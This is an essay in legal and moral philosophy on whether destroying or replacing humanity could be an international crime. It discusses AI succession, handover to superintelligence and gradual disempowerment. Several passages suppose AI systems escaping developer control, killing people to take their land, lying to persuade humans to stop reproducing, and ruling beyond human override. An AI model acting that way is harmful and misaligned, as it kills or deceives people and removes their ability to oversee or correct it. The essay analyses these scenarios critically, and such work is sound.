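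She identifies that damage as the loss of human security. Narrowly defined, security is freedom from threats to life and limb, and broader definitions add freedom from hunger, disease and repression. Security also depends on future prospects, so a family with food today but no prospect of any next month is not secure. The survivors of a climate collapse would lack security in all these senses, and so would their children. The victims in McKinnon's account are therefore present and future people, and a prosecutor could describe what each of them stood to lose without a theory of why the species matters.

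This makes postericide easier to defend than a crime against the species would be. McKinnon admits that May's theory would exclude postericide, because its perpetrators do not select victims by group. But postericide fits Altman and Wellman's simpler idea that international courts protect basic rights from widespread violation.

Basing the offence on human security also limits it. Human security can collapse without any risk of extinction, and McKinnon mentions two other possible causes: a tyrannical world government and extreme inequality in the goods people need to survive. The people in the dispossession case would therefore be victims long before their numbers fell, and postericide would add something only once the decline threatened to become irreversible. If humanity could end while everyone stayed secure, McKinnon's reason for the offence would no longer apply.

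### When most people stop having children

McKinnon discusses a case very similar to the childless one. In her case, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement persuades most people to stop having children. Within a hundred years humanity is close to extinction, with only a few pockets of people who still reproduce. She thinks this would damage everyone's security, including that of the people who chose not to have children.

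That creates a problem for McKinnon. If each person has a right to security that every other individual has a duty to respect, people who don't have children would seem to violate the rights of everyone whose security suffers as a result, so they would have a duty to reproduce. They would even violate their own rights, since their own security suffers too. McKinnon finds both conclusions hard to accept, because the freedom not to have children is central to any account of liberty. Following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, she suggests treating security as a public good, like the administration of justice, and leaves open whether individuals can have rights to such a good.

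The example separates a bad situation from a wrongful act. McKinnon applies the same distinction to climate change. She does not think ordinary people act wrongly when they emit greenhouse gases in their daily lives, and she would reserve the criminal law for governments, companies and others with far more influence.

The movement's organisers are a harder case. They want humanity to die out, and a worldwide campaign is systematic conduct by a group. If it worked, it would be fit to bring about near extinction, so a literal reading of McKinnon's definition seems to cover them. She could reply that an offender must impose an *impermissible* danger on somebody, and that honest persuasion imposes no such danger because each listener can refuse. That is a fair answer, but it relies on the listeners' consent rather than the wording of the offence.

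In the childless case, everyone stops having children, and AI systems grow the food and nurse the old. Unlike in McKinnon's case, nobody is left in a dwindling settlement without a hospital. If the machines are reliable, people remain as secure until they die as they were at forty. The absence of births could still be called an extinction mechanism, because it would end the species if it continued. But it would lack the harm that is supposed to justify the offence, so a court that considered the law's purpose would have no reason to convict.

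### Torres's crime of omnicide

Émile Torres has argued for an international convention against omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. The American philosopher John Somerville used the word during the Cold War for the killing of everyone by nuclear weapons. Torres thinks a convention is urgent because new technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses could allow many states and private actors, each acting alone, to end humanity.

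Torres also holds that omnicide is distinct from genocide and from crimes against humanity, and the existing definitions support this. Suppose a biologist thinks that human life is a mistake and secretly releases a virus designed to kill everybody. He does not single out a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, so his act fits the definition of genocide poorly. He acts alone, so he is not carrying out the policy of a state or organisation, which Article 7 requires for crimes against humanity. National laws would still apply to him, and in Britain he could get a life sentence just for developing the virus as a weapon. But a conviction under those laws would not reflect his intent to leave nobody alive.

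Omnicide requires intention, which makes it much narrower than postericide. If a company released an AI system knowing that it might kill everyone but hoping that it wouldn't, its managers could be guilty of postericide but not of omnicide. Far more people are careless than want humanity dead, so a convention that covered only intentional acts would miss much of the danger. States could add a lesser offence for recklessness, much as manslaughter exists beside murder.

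It is less clear whom the law would protect. "The destruction of humanity" could mean killing everyone, in which case omnicide is murder on the largest possible scale and its victims are individuals. That reading fits Torres's view that extinction is bad mainly because of how it comes about. The phrase could also mean ending the species by any method, including by refusing to have children. Oddly, a woman who stayed childless to help end humanity would then be guilty, while a neighbour who stayed childless because she liked to travel would be innocent. The law sometimes punishes an otherwise innocent act because of the intention behind it, such as carrying a crowbar to break into a house. But the burglar intends to wrong a householder, and it is difficult to say whom the first woman intends to wrong.

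Torres imagines a superintelligence that talks everyone out of having children. Suppose a programmer built it for that purpose and it succeeded by lying. The programmer would have destroyed humanity on purpose without killing anyone. A convention that required killing would not apply to him, which seems wrong. A convention that covered extinction by fraud as well as by force would apply, but only because the superintelligence lied.

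### Ecocide

The closest current proposal is ecocide, which would add to the Rome Statute a crime that need not harm any human being. An expert panel convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaign organisation, published the leading definition in June 2021. Vanuatu, with Fiji and Samoa, proposed the crime to the members of the International Criminal Court in September 2024.

The full proposal, in the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024), defines ecocide as unlawful or wanton acts by a person who knows there is a substantial likelihood that they will do severe environmental harm, which must also be widespread or long-term. An act is wanton if the person recklessly disregards damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. A mining executive who poisoned a remote valley and wiped out the only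 population of a frog species might be guilty, even if no human had ever depended on the valley.

Supporters of the proposal disagree about what it protects. Mackintosh (2021), in *200 Words to Save the Planet*, argued that international jurisdiction is justified because environmental damage in one country affects people across the globe. This argument supports a law protecting the ozone layer more easily than one protecting frogs. Killean, in *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?*, thinks the main attraction of a separate crime is that it would treat the destruction of nature as a harm in its own right. She therefore dislikes the comparison with economic benefits, which implies that a project may be allowed to do severe damage if it is profitable enough. She also points out that the Court can award reparations only to people and legal persons such as organisations, so a forest could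 not receive any.

Human extinction could arguably count as ecocide under the proposal, because damage is widespread if "an entire ecosystem or species" suffers it, the environment includes the biosphere, and *Homo sapiens* is a species in the biosphere. But the text lists grave impacts on human life among the effects of environmental damage, which suggests that its drafters did not see people as part of the environment. Judges would also have to construe the definition strictly. And a peaceful human extinction would probably benefit most other species, unless the AI successors built over their habitats.

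The draft also extends "acts" to omissions, including cumulative ones, but this does not seem to make people liable for failing to have children. Killean observes that liability for an omission needs a clear account of the duty the person owed. A factory owner may have a duty to install filters, but nobody has shown that a couple has a duty to reproduce, and a law on environmental damage would not create one.

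Killean suggests absolute bans on some kinds of harm, including the extinction of a species, whatever the economic benefits. This looks more helpful to someone who wants to protect the human species for its own sake. But conservation law protects a species against what people do to it, and doesn't punish the species itself for failing to breed. A ban on this model could cover somebody who sterilised humanity, but it would not cover a humanity that had simply stopped having children.

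The proposal has gained support but is not close to adoption. *Paper on Ecocide for presentation at the ICCBA General Assembly* (Weiss, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) lists the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria, the Republic of the Congo and Burundi among the states that have since backed it. An amendment needs a two-thirds majority of the Court's members, followed by ratification, according to the Brussels Times article *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*. In 2025 the working group that considers amendments concentrated on the crime of aggression instead. The member states are meeting in The Hague from 30 November to 7 December 2026, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026).

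Mehta (2026), in *Criminalising Catastrophe*, still described ecocide as a proposal in November and discussed a rival plan. The International Union for Conservation of Nature and the American branch of the International Law Association want states to include "environmental destruction" in the planned convention on crimes against humanity. Governments may find this easier to accept than ecocide, but the convention copies the structure of Article 7, so a prosecutor would have to prove an attack on a civilian population, which ecocide, unusually, does not require.

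Weiss and colleagues, writing for the association of lawyers practising at the Court, support the amendment but warn that the Rome Statute's focus on human victims clashes with a crime that protects ecosystems. They also warn that the Court, short of money and under sanctions, is not well equipped to take on another crime. National legislators have moved faster. According to Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News*, Belgium's ecocide law came into force on 1 September 2026, and Croatia's government approved a proposal two weeks later.

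So states are willing to consider a crime without human victims, but most of the political support for it comes from concern about the damage that pollution and climate change do to people. Vanuatu, for example, is a low-lying country threatened by rising seas. A crime of ending humanity peacefully would have no threatened country to campaign for it.

### Laws against building dangerous AI

A ban on building dangerous AI would be a more direct way to prevent AI succession. Recent laws and proposals on AI disasters, including those without criminal penalties, show what legislators and campaigners want to protect. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a system escapes its developer's control and contributes to the death or serious injury of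 more than fifty people or to over a billion dollars of damage. A developer that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to a million dollars.

In the same month, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers of advanced AI take part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least a million dollars a day for those who released a system without doing so. The programme would test for signs that people might lose control of the system, and for threats to infrastructure, civil liberties and the labour market. These protected interests are broader than in California, and some would be relevant to the dispossession case, but they all belong to people who are alive.

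The most ambitious of these texts is a draft international agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published in November 2025. Under it, states would stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The researchers warned that a superintelligence that did not share human goals could cause human extinction, that the race to build one could destabilise relations between states, and that malicious people could misuse it. They wanted the halt to last until development could proceed without these risks.

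Under that time limit, the ban could end once somebody had proved that a superintelligence was safe, so the agreement's purpose is to protect people from being killed or overpowered. Keeping the world in human hands forever would require states to maintain the ban even after such a proof. An AI system that looked after the last generation of humans kindly and then inherited an empty planet might pass every safety test.

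A legislator could go further and make it a crime to build any AI system able to displace humanity. States have passed similar laws about weapons, and a scientist who develops a biological weapon commits an offence even if he never uses it. But the harm a biological weapon does is clear, while "displace" could refer to work, government, friendship or the whole future. The drafters would have to choose which meaning the law covers, and most of the options would involve something that living people stand to lose.

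The offence would also work badly if people stopped having children. It would prevent AI systems from inheriting the world, but it would not prevent humanity from dying out, and the last people would grow old without capable machines to nurse them. If legislators wanted to keep the species going, a ban on AI would target the wrong conduct. If they only wanted to prevent machines from taking humanity's place, they would need to explain why an empty world was better than one with AI systems.

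### Trying the crime before it is complete

The penalty in any law against destroying humanity might seem pointless, because nobody could impose it if the crime succeeded. There would be no police, no courts and probably no defendant.

The objection defeats only a law that requires the result to have happened. The Genocide Convention already punishes conspiracy, attempt and public incitement, and a convention on omnicide could do the same. Britain punishes preparation for terrorism with up to life imprisonment, so the police do not have to wait for an attack. McKinnon's proposed offence avoids the problem because it would punish people for creating the danger.

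A more serious worry is whether the new crime would deter anyone. A man who wants everyone dead, himself included, will not fear prison, but his supplier, laboratory assistant and banker may, and a criminal law would give the police grounds to search his premises. The law might deter reckless executives better than fanatics, because executives expect to survive and have careers to lose. McKinnon says they might respond by hiding what they were doing, which could make the danger worse. She also concedes that a new crime might weaken an already fragile system of international law. Nobody can settle either point by argument, and both would depend on how well states could inspect laboratories and companies.

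The objection doesn't apply to the altered-descendants case, because the descendants would presumably have courts of their own. But if the change took many generations, the people who began it would be long dead. The judges might also be glad of the conduct they were judging, since they would owe their existence to it.

In the childless case, courts could keep holding trials for decades after births stopped, with living defendants and ample evidence. The judges would themselves belong to the last generation. They could punish anyone who had lied to others or sterilised them. But they could stop the extinction itself only by forcing people to have children, and the women they forced would be the first clear victims.

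## Which of the two frames can account for replacement by AI?

The childless case matters more because some people want AI systems to inherit the world. In September 2025 the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held a symposium in New York about what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to take their place. The journalist Sigal Samuel, who attended, reported in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that the guests included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked whether people should let AI carry the flame if it could take it further and have better experiences than any human could. One guest, a researcher at a large AI company, said he would not mind if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human writing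 and he thought the human spirit would live on in them.

### Successionists and handoverists

Samuel calls people with such views AI successionists, but they don't all want the same thing. Faggella opposes tormenting or destroying people, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), though his position would still allow digital species to replace them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks that succession is inevitable and that people should not resist it, as Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people, according to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

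The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, distinguishes successionists from "handoverists", who want people to survive but would let AI decide humanity's future. She quotes a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He did not prefer this outcome but could see no other option once superintelligence exists.

Others do prefer it. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems could become more virtuous than people, and much better and faster at difficult decisions. They would first have to show that they were not scheming, that they changed their moral views for good reasons, and that they could make good decisions when less was at stake, for example by running a company. The blogger compares this to representative democracy, in which voters also let others decide for them. But voters can dismiss their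 representatives, whereas Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to end up controlling the legal system, which would be very hard to reverse.

The heads of the leading AI companies publicly reject handing control to AI. On 25 November 2026, Madison Mills of Axios reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that, according to her sources, many people at Anthropic think humans should leave some of their decisions to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already called a gradual handover a "terrible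 idea".

Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's own writing and the statements of other Anthropic leaders are evidence against his disavowal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, largely accepts the denials but finds no plan to back them up. The only alternative to a handover he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI. This is a serious problem for the companies, because they can sincerely oppose a handover while working towards one.

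### Does the flame need a new torch?

Faggella's argument resembles Sidgwick's preference for the largest total of happiness, and it too fails if the successors feel nothing. It also doesn't require anyone to disappear, since humans could create successors and go on living. A reader of Nina Panickssery's post *why i am not a successionist* proposed that people who want ordinary human lives should have everything within a billion light years, and those who want to create as much value as possible should have the rest. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a similar compromise. If AI systems could fill distant galaxies, Earth would be a negligible part of what they had, so successionists need to explain why humans would be an obstacle.

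Panickssery concedes that she could not justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder people could replace them.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the AI risk researcher Jan Kulveit, offers an explanation of why successionism spreads. People who build AI know the arguments that it is dangerous but also want to think well of themselves, and believing that replacement would be good relieves the tension. One reader complained that Kulveit was explaining his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. The complaint is fair, because a comforting belief can still be true. Kulveit's appendix contains better arguments. Most people want their children to inherit the future,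 so he thinks successionists could succeed mainly by force or trickery. He allows that a wiser humanity might one day choose a handover after reflection, which he considers very different from drifting into one.

### When replacement would not be extinction

Some philosophers define humanity so broadly that AI succession would not necessarily end it. Bostrom, for example, defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), count as human any descendants of *Homo sapiens* with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. By their definition, altered descendants would almost certainly be human. The AI systems in the childless case would be human only if they counted as descendants and had that moral status, which may depend on whether they are conscious.

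In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger asked whether humanity would be extinct if only emulations, computer simulations of human minds, were still running. They thought people might agree on what counts as extinction more easily than on what would benefit humanity. That seems optimistic, since people could easily disagree about the emulations. In a 2025 paper on AI risk, Herman Cappelen and his co-authors counted a loss of autonomy as one way humanity could fail to survive. By that definition, humanity would not survive in the dispossession case, even with billions of people still alive.

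Broad definitions of humanity are useful for asking how much value the future might contain, but they would produce strange results in criminal law. If a statute prohibited the destruction of humanity and used Bostrom's definition, a man who killed everybody but left intelligent machines running would not have broken it. But the last woman alive in the childless case would be guilty if she switched off the machines shortly before she died.

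Calling AI systems our children has a similar effect. The roboticist Hans Moravec called them "mind children", and Sutton has compared them to children who grow up and go their own way. The comparison makes AI succession seem like ordinary inheritance, but most people had no part in making these systems, and ordinary children don't need the rest of the family to die out. Definitions can change whether we call an outcome extinction, but not who gets hurt or who had a say, so it is better to examine the cases directly.

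### Verdicts on the four cases

Here the species is *Homo sapiens*, and the verdicts are moral ones unless they mention Article 7 of the Rome Statute.

| Case | Humanity frame | Species frame |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | Wrong, because people lose their lives. Article 7 reaches only humans who intend or knowingly support the attack. | Wrong if the line ends. If enough people survive to continue it, the deaths alone do not count. |
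| Dispossession | Wrong, because people lose rights, livelihoods and a say. Article 7 rarely applies without a deliberate attack. | Wrong only once the decline threatens the line. |
| Childless | No wrong if everyone's consent is real. | Wrong, and equally wrong if no AI exists. |
| Altered descendants | No wrong if the change is free and nobody suffers for refusing it. | Wrong if the present human form matters. Probably not wrong if only the line of descent does. |

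### Who would stand trial in the killing case?

Suppose a general orders AI-controlled drones to kill everyone outside his bunker. The elements of Article 7 fit his conduct fairly well. He has committed murder and extermination, using the drones as his weapons. The attack is widespread, and civilians are its main target. He is carrying out the policy of a state or an organisation, and he knows what he is doing. If a few survivors could hold a trial, they could convict him.

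A company that releases an AI system for profit is a harder case. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco put the probability of human extinction at 10 per cent or higher. Suppose the company's executives think their own system carries that risk and release it anyway, and the system kills nearly everyone to take the land they live on.

The deaths are easy to prove, but the attack must be directed against civilians, and the executives did not direct an attack at anyone. The company might count as an organisation under the broader test the judges used in the Kenyan case, but its policy was to sell a product, not to attack civilians. The AI systems may have had a policy of killing people, and the Statute does not define "organisation", so a prosecutor could argue that a large group of AI agents working together was one. She could then charge a technician who knowingly gave them access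 to weapons. The judges would have to decide whether an organisation needs human members, and the rule of strict construction would favour the technician.

The requirement of intent is the biggest obstacle. The executives did not mean to kill anyone, and a 10 per cent chance is far from an outcome that "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Recklessness is not enough, even though a one-in-ten chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. The Statute also makes civilian superiors liable if they consciously disregard clear information that their subordinates are committing crimes. This rule probably does not make the executives liable either, because the subordinates must themselves commit crimes under the Statute, and the Court has jurisdiction only over natural persons.

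The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants to close this gap earlier. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that states should criminalise efforts to build AI systems that could overpower people and are designed to have their own self-interest. Like McKinnon's postericide, this offence would protect living people from a danger, and it would not need a theory about the species.

The species frame counts the end of the human species as a loss beyond the deaths. That loss may make the crime worse, but on its own it leaves out most of what is wrong. If the general kept ten thousand healthy young people in his bunker, he would have killed nearly eight billion people, but the species could recover.

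### Political animals without a say

Kulveit and five colleagues argued in a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment" that states and economies have looked after people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. AI could remove that need. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists both a sudden takeover and this kind of slow replacement, across all economic, political and social functions, as routes to extinction or permanent disempowerment.

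In a hypothetical country, AI companies do nearly all the work and pay nearly all the taxes. The government arrests nobody, but it stops repairing schools because the economy no longer needs educated workers. Data centres outbid families for land and electricity. Elections still take place, but ministers leave the decisions to AI systems that nobody can overrule. Young people can't afford homes, and each generation is smaller than the last.

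Luban's theory explains well why this should alarm everyone, since people in the imagined country depend on organised power as much as ever but can no longer restrain it. However, his theory concerns persecution and killing, whereas this government neglects its people. Neglect can be just as harmful, and a parent who stops feeding a child is no better than one who beats her. But the parent knows what will happen, while thousands of officials and managers in the imagined country may each make a defensible decision without intending the result.

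If officials cut off food to clear land for data centres, they would probably be committing a crime against humanity. If people became too poor to buy food, prosecutors would struggle to find a policy or an attack. They might try persecution, which involves severely depriving members of a group of their rights. Until now, "human beings" has not been a useful description of a persecuted group, because the persecutors were human too. With AI systems in charge, it would distinguish those who lost their rights from those who gained power. But the Statute limits persecution to grounds such as race, religion and gender, and others that international law universally recognises as impermissible, which do not yet include a preference for machines over humans.

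So under the humanity frame, we can show that people have been wronged here, even though present law would often fail to identify a criminal. The species frame is less able to account for the wrong. Mills reported Musk's claim that humans will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. Domestication has helped dogs as a lineage, since there are hundreds of millions of them and only a few hundred thousand wolves. If AI systems kept ten billion people healthy and fertile but gave them no say in their future, the human species would likewise be flourishing, so any objection would have to be made on behalf of the people rather than the species.

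### What is left to say when consent is real

Once the childless case meets the conditions for real consent, the humanity frame has very little to add.

Kant's view of dignity doesn't show that the last generation would be wrong to have no children. He thought that people must respect humanity in themselves as well as in others, so some acts are wrong even when the only person affected agrees to them. The German court in the peep-show case treated dignity the same way. But the members of the last generation don't degrade themselves. They work, argue, fall in love and die old, and only decline to have children. Panickssery's preference for her own kind doesn't show that they are wrong either, because she would be free to act on it by having children. If her children then had children, this would no longer be the childless case.

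The frame can still cover how the AI systems come to inherit. Each couple can decide whether to have a child, but none of them owns the world's power stations, farmland and armies. A company that put its own machines in charge of these without asking anybody would wrong the last generation during its lifetime, even if those people had freely chosen to be the last.

Under the species frame, the childless case is directly wrong because the human line ends. It would be just as wrong if another animal, rather than AI, took humanity's place. If AI systems ruled the galaxy while a million people lived and multiplied on one large island, the species frame would give no grounds for objection. The frame therefore explains what might be wrong with humanity ending, but not with its being replaced.

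### Descendants who are no longer *Homo sapiens*

The altered-descendants case is closer to what some influential people say they want. Torres (2025) recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked him in 2025 whether the human race should survive. He then said yes and called for transforming people's hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the word "successionism" obscures this ambition. Many people in the technology industry reject separate AI heirs but want posthumans, transformed versions of human beings, to replace the biological species.

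Panickssery accepts replacement if it is very gradual, with each generation endorsing the next and nobody being replaced at any particular moment. She compares this to evolution from apes. She contrasts it with a world where chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The comparison is helpful, but the objection to the llamas' takeover rests largely on the sterilisation, and would be weaker if the chimps had willingly stopped breeding.

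A ban on changing the species would prohibit too much. If someone had enforced one among earlier human species, *Homo sapiens* might never have evolved. It would also stop parents from removing the gene for a fatal disease from their descendants, unless it allowed small changes, and many small changes can add up to a new species. Legislators could instead prohibit any modification that left people unable to have children with the rest of humanity. This rule is much clearer, but it protects people's chances of finding partners, and it would still allow descendants to become very strange as long as they could interbreed.

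The humanity frame concerns what happens to people who refuse. A biologist at Faggella's symposium hoped to let AI direct the merger of humans and machines, and expected only a select group of people to get through it. The others would have an obvious grievance. Commenters on Panickssery's post discussed the subtler danger that a modified majority might come to regard having an unmodified child as abuse and forbid it. Consent could also be invalid among enthusiasts, some of whom want to upload their minds to computers. If uploading destroys the brain, and the resulting program is a different person who only remembers being the patient, then the patient has died after agreeing to something else.

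French law on crimes against the human species would cover little of this. Its two main offences concern eugenic selection and the birth of genetic copies. The biologist's plan might count as organising the selection of persons. But an engineer who builds a machine neither selects persons nor causes the birth of a child, so building it would fall outside the wording even if the machine replaced everyone on earth. A court could not extend the offences to cover it, because French judges must also interpret criminal law strictly.

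### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of speciesism for not wanting digital minds to take over. The philosopher Peter Singer had popularised the word in the 1970s, and *Science and Speciesism* quotes his definition of it as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. If a machine can think, suffer and love, it's hard to see why being made of silicon should count against it. Matthew Barnett, in *A reflection on the posts I have written*, argues that anyone who would treat AI systems as property, or deny them the freedom to pursue their own goals, needs an ethical reason beyond the fact that the systems aren't human.

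Bernard Williams gave the best-known reply in "The Human Prejudice", which François Jaquet, a critic of speciesism, lists as a defence of it. Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. If a human being defended the aliens' conclusion, he thought, the only question left would be which side that person was on. Samuel makes the related point that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to us.

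But a racist can also ask which side people are on, and one of Panickssery's readers remarked that he has a hardwired preference for hurting those who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. Loyalty therefore needs limits. A father may save his own daughter from a fire before a stranger, but he may not burn down the stranger's house to make room for her. Within such limits, preferring humans seems reasonable, and it justifies people in refusing to be replaced by AI. It does not justify punishing people who lack the preference, as a species offence would in the childless case.

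Impartiality may not oblige humans to make way for AI either. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers the view that full moral status has a threshold. On this view, a brilliant surgeon has no more right to life than a forgetful pensioner, because both are above the threshold. Superhuman AI systems might then be our equals, however far above it they were. A successionist could reply that moral concern should be proportional to the capacity for pleasure and pain. But *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* points out that if an insect has a millionth of a person's capacity, a few million insects would then matter more than a person. Most people would sooner give up the principle than accept this. Equal moral status gives AI systems a claim to share the world with humans, but no claim to replace them.

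### Vagueness, forced births and worthy successors

Nobody can say exactly when altered descendants would stop being *Homo sapiens*. Vague boundaries are common in law, and legislators often deal with them by setting a definite cutoff, such as the age of adulthood. Here they would first have to know what the cutoff was for. Someone who values the line of descent would set it in a different place from someone who values the present human form, and might not set one at all. Choosing a maximum number of altered genes would not settle their disagreement.

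The species frame also seems to lead to compulsory childbirth, as in Ceaușescu's Romania. Its defenders can reply that the duty to continue humanity falls on institutions. Governments would have to keep maternity wards open and help people who want families, and prosecutors would pursue anyone who secretly made others infertile, but no woman would have to have a child. This is a good reply, but it means the frame no longer covers the childless case, in which people could have children but none do.

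Successionists object instead that protecting the human species forever would exclude successors who deserved to take its place. This objection is strongest when humanity is about to die out anyway. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed in 2024 that humanoid robots might preserve what is valuable about humans if, say, an incurable virus were killing everyone. Alexandre Erler, in his commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, describes the idea as an insurance policy. Even Panickssery thinks building a worthy successor would be worth trying if human extinction were almost inevitable. A sensible law would therefore let people build successors as a backup in case humanity dies out.

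If humanity is in no such danger, there is little reason to hurry, since the universe has lasted nearly fourteen billion years and will still exist in a thousand years. Kulveit warns that nobody yet understands consciousness or value well enough to know what replacement would destroy, and replacement may be irreversible. But this argument supports waiting rather than refusing forever, so it protects the species only until people know more.

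### A right to decide together

Kulveit, Teslo and Amodei all object, in different ways, to somebody deciding humanity's future without asking everyone else. Their objection suggests a position between the two frames, in which living people have a right to take part in decisions about what becomes of humanity, and are wronged by anyone who makes such a decision for them. The victims are actual people, as in the humanity frame, but the decision they are excluded from concerns the species as a whole.

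This right has some basis in law, since under the two main human rights covenants of 1966 all peoples may freely determine their political status. The drafters were thinking of colonies and nations, though, and applying the rule to all peoples together would be new. Annas, Andrews and Isasi relied on a similar idea in their argument against cloning. The right also satisfies Roxin's test, since individuals can hardly develop freely if they have no say in the conditions they live under.

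An offence built on it could reach conduct that Article 7 misses. Suppose an executive secretly deployed an AI system that no government could ever overrule. The executive would be guilty even if the system ruled well and nobody died. Drift is harder to prosecute, because there may be no single decision. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears people will no longer understand finance, politics or science within twenty years. People cannot decide about something they don't understand, so governments would have to keep the choice open, for example by making sure that enough people could still run a power grid and shut an AI system down.

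What people could decide is less clear. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can freely sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. A permanent handover would be worse, because people alive today would vote for it and their great-grandchildren would live under rulers they had never chosen and could not remove. In the childless case, there are no great-grandchildren to bind. On this position, then, a benevolent AI ruling humanity forever is more objectionable than humanity freely coming to an end. This follows from caring about people's control over their own lives, though it may sound perverse, and only someone who values the continuation of the species for its own sake has to reject it.

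No procedure exists for eight billion people to decide something together. Requiring unanimity would let one person block every change, while a simple majority could hand the world over to AI against the wishes of nearly four billion people. A reasonable rule might require much broader agreement for irreversible steps than for those the next generation could undo. Bentham's Bulldog would object that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them, especially if they affect far more AI minds than humans. But people disagree about what a good decision would be, and a wise adviser can explain her reasons and still let people vote.

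The hardest question about who should vote is whether AI systems should. If some of them are conscious, it would be unjust to decide their future without them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving digital minds political rights, and expects that they could eventually become numerous enough to make nearly all the decisions. A company with enough computers could then copy an AI citizen ten billion times and outvote everyone on earth. States already decide whom to admit as citizens, so people could insist on approving new AI voters before anyone created them. That would not settle whether to give votes to conscious systems that are already running and never agreed to be switched on.
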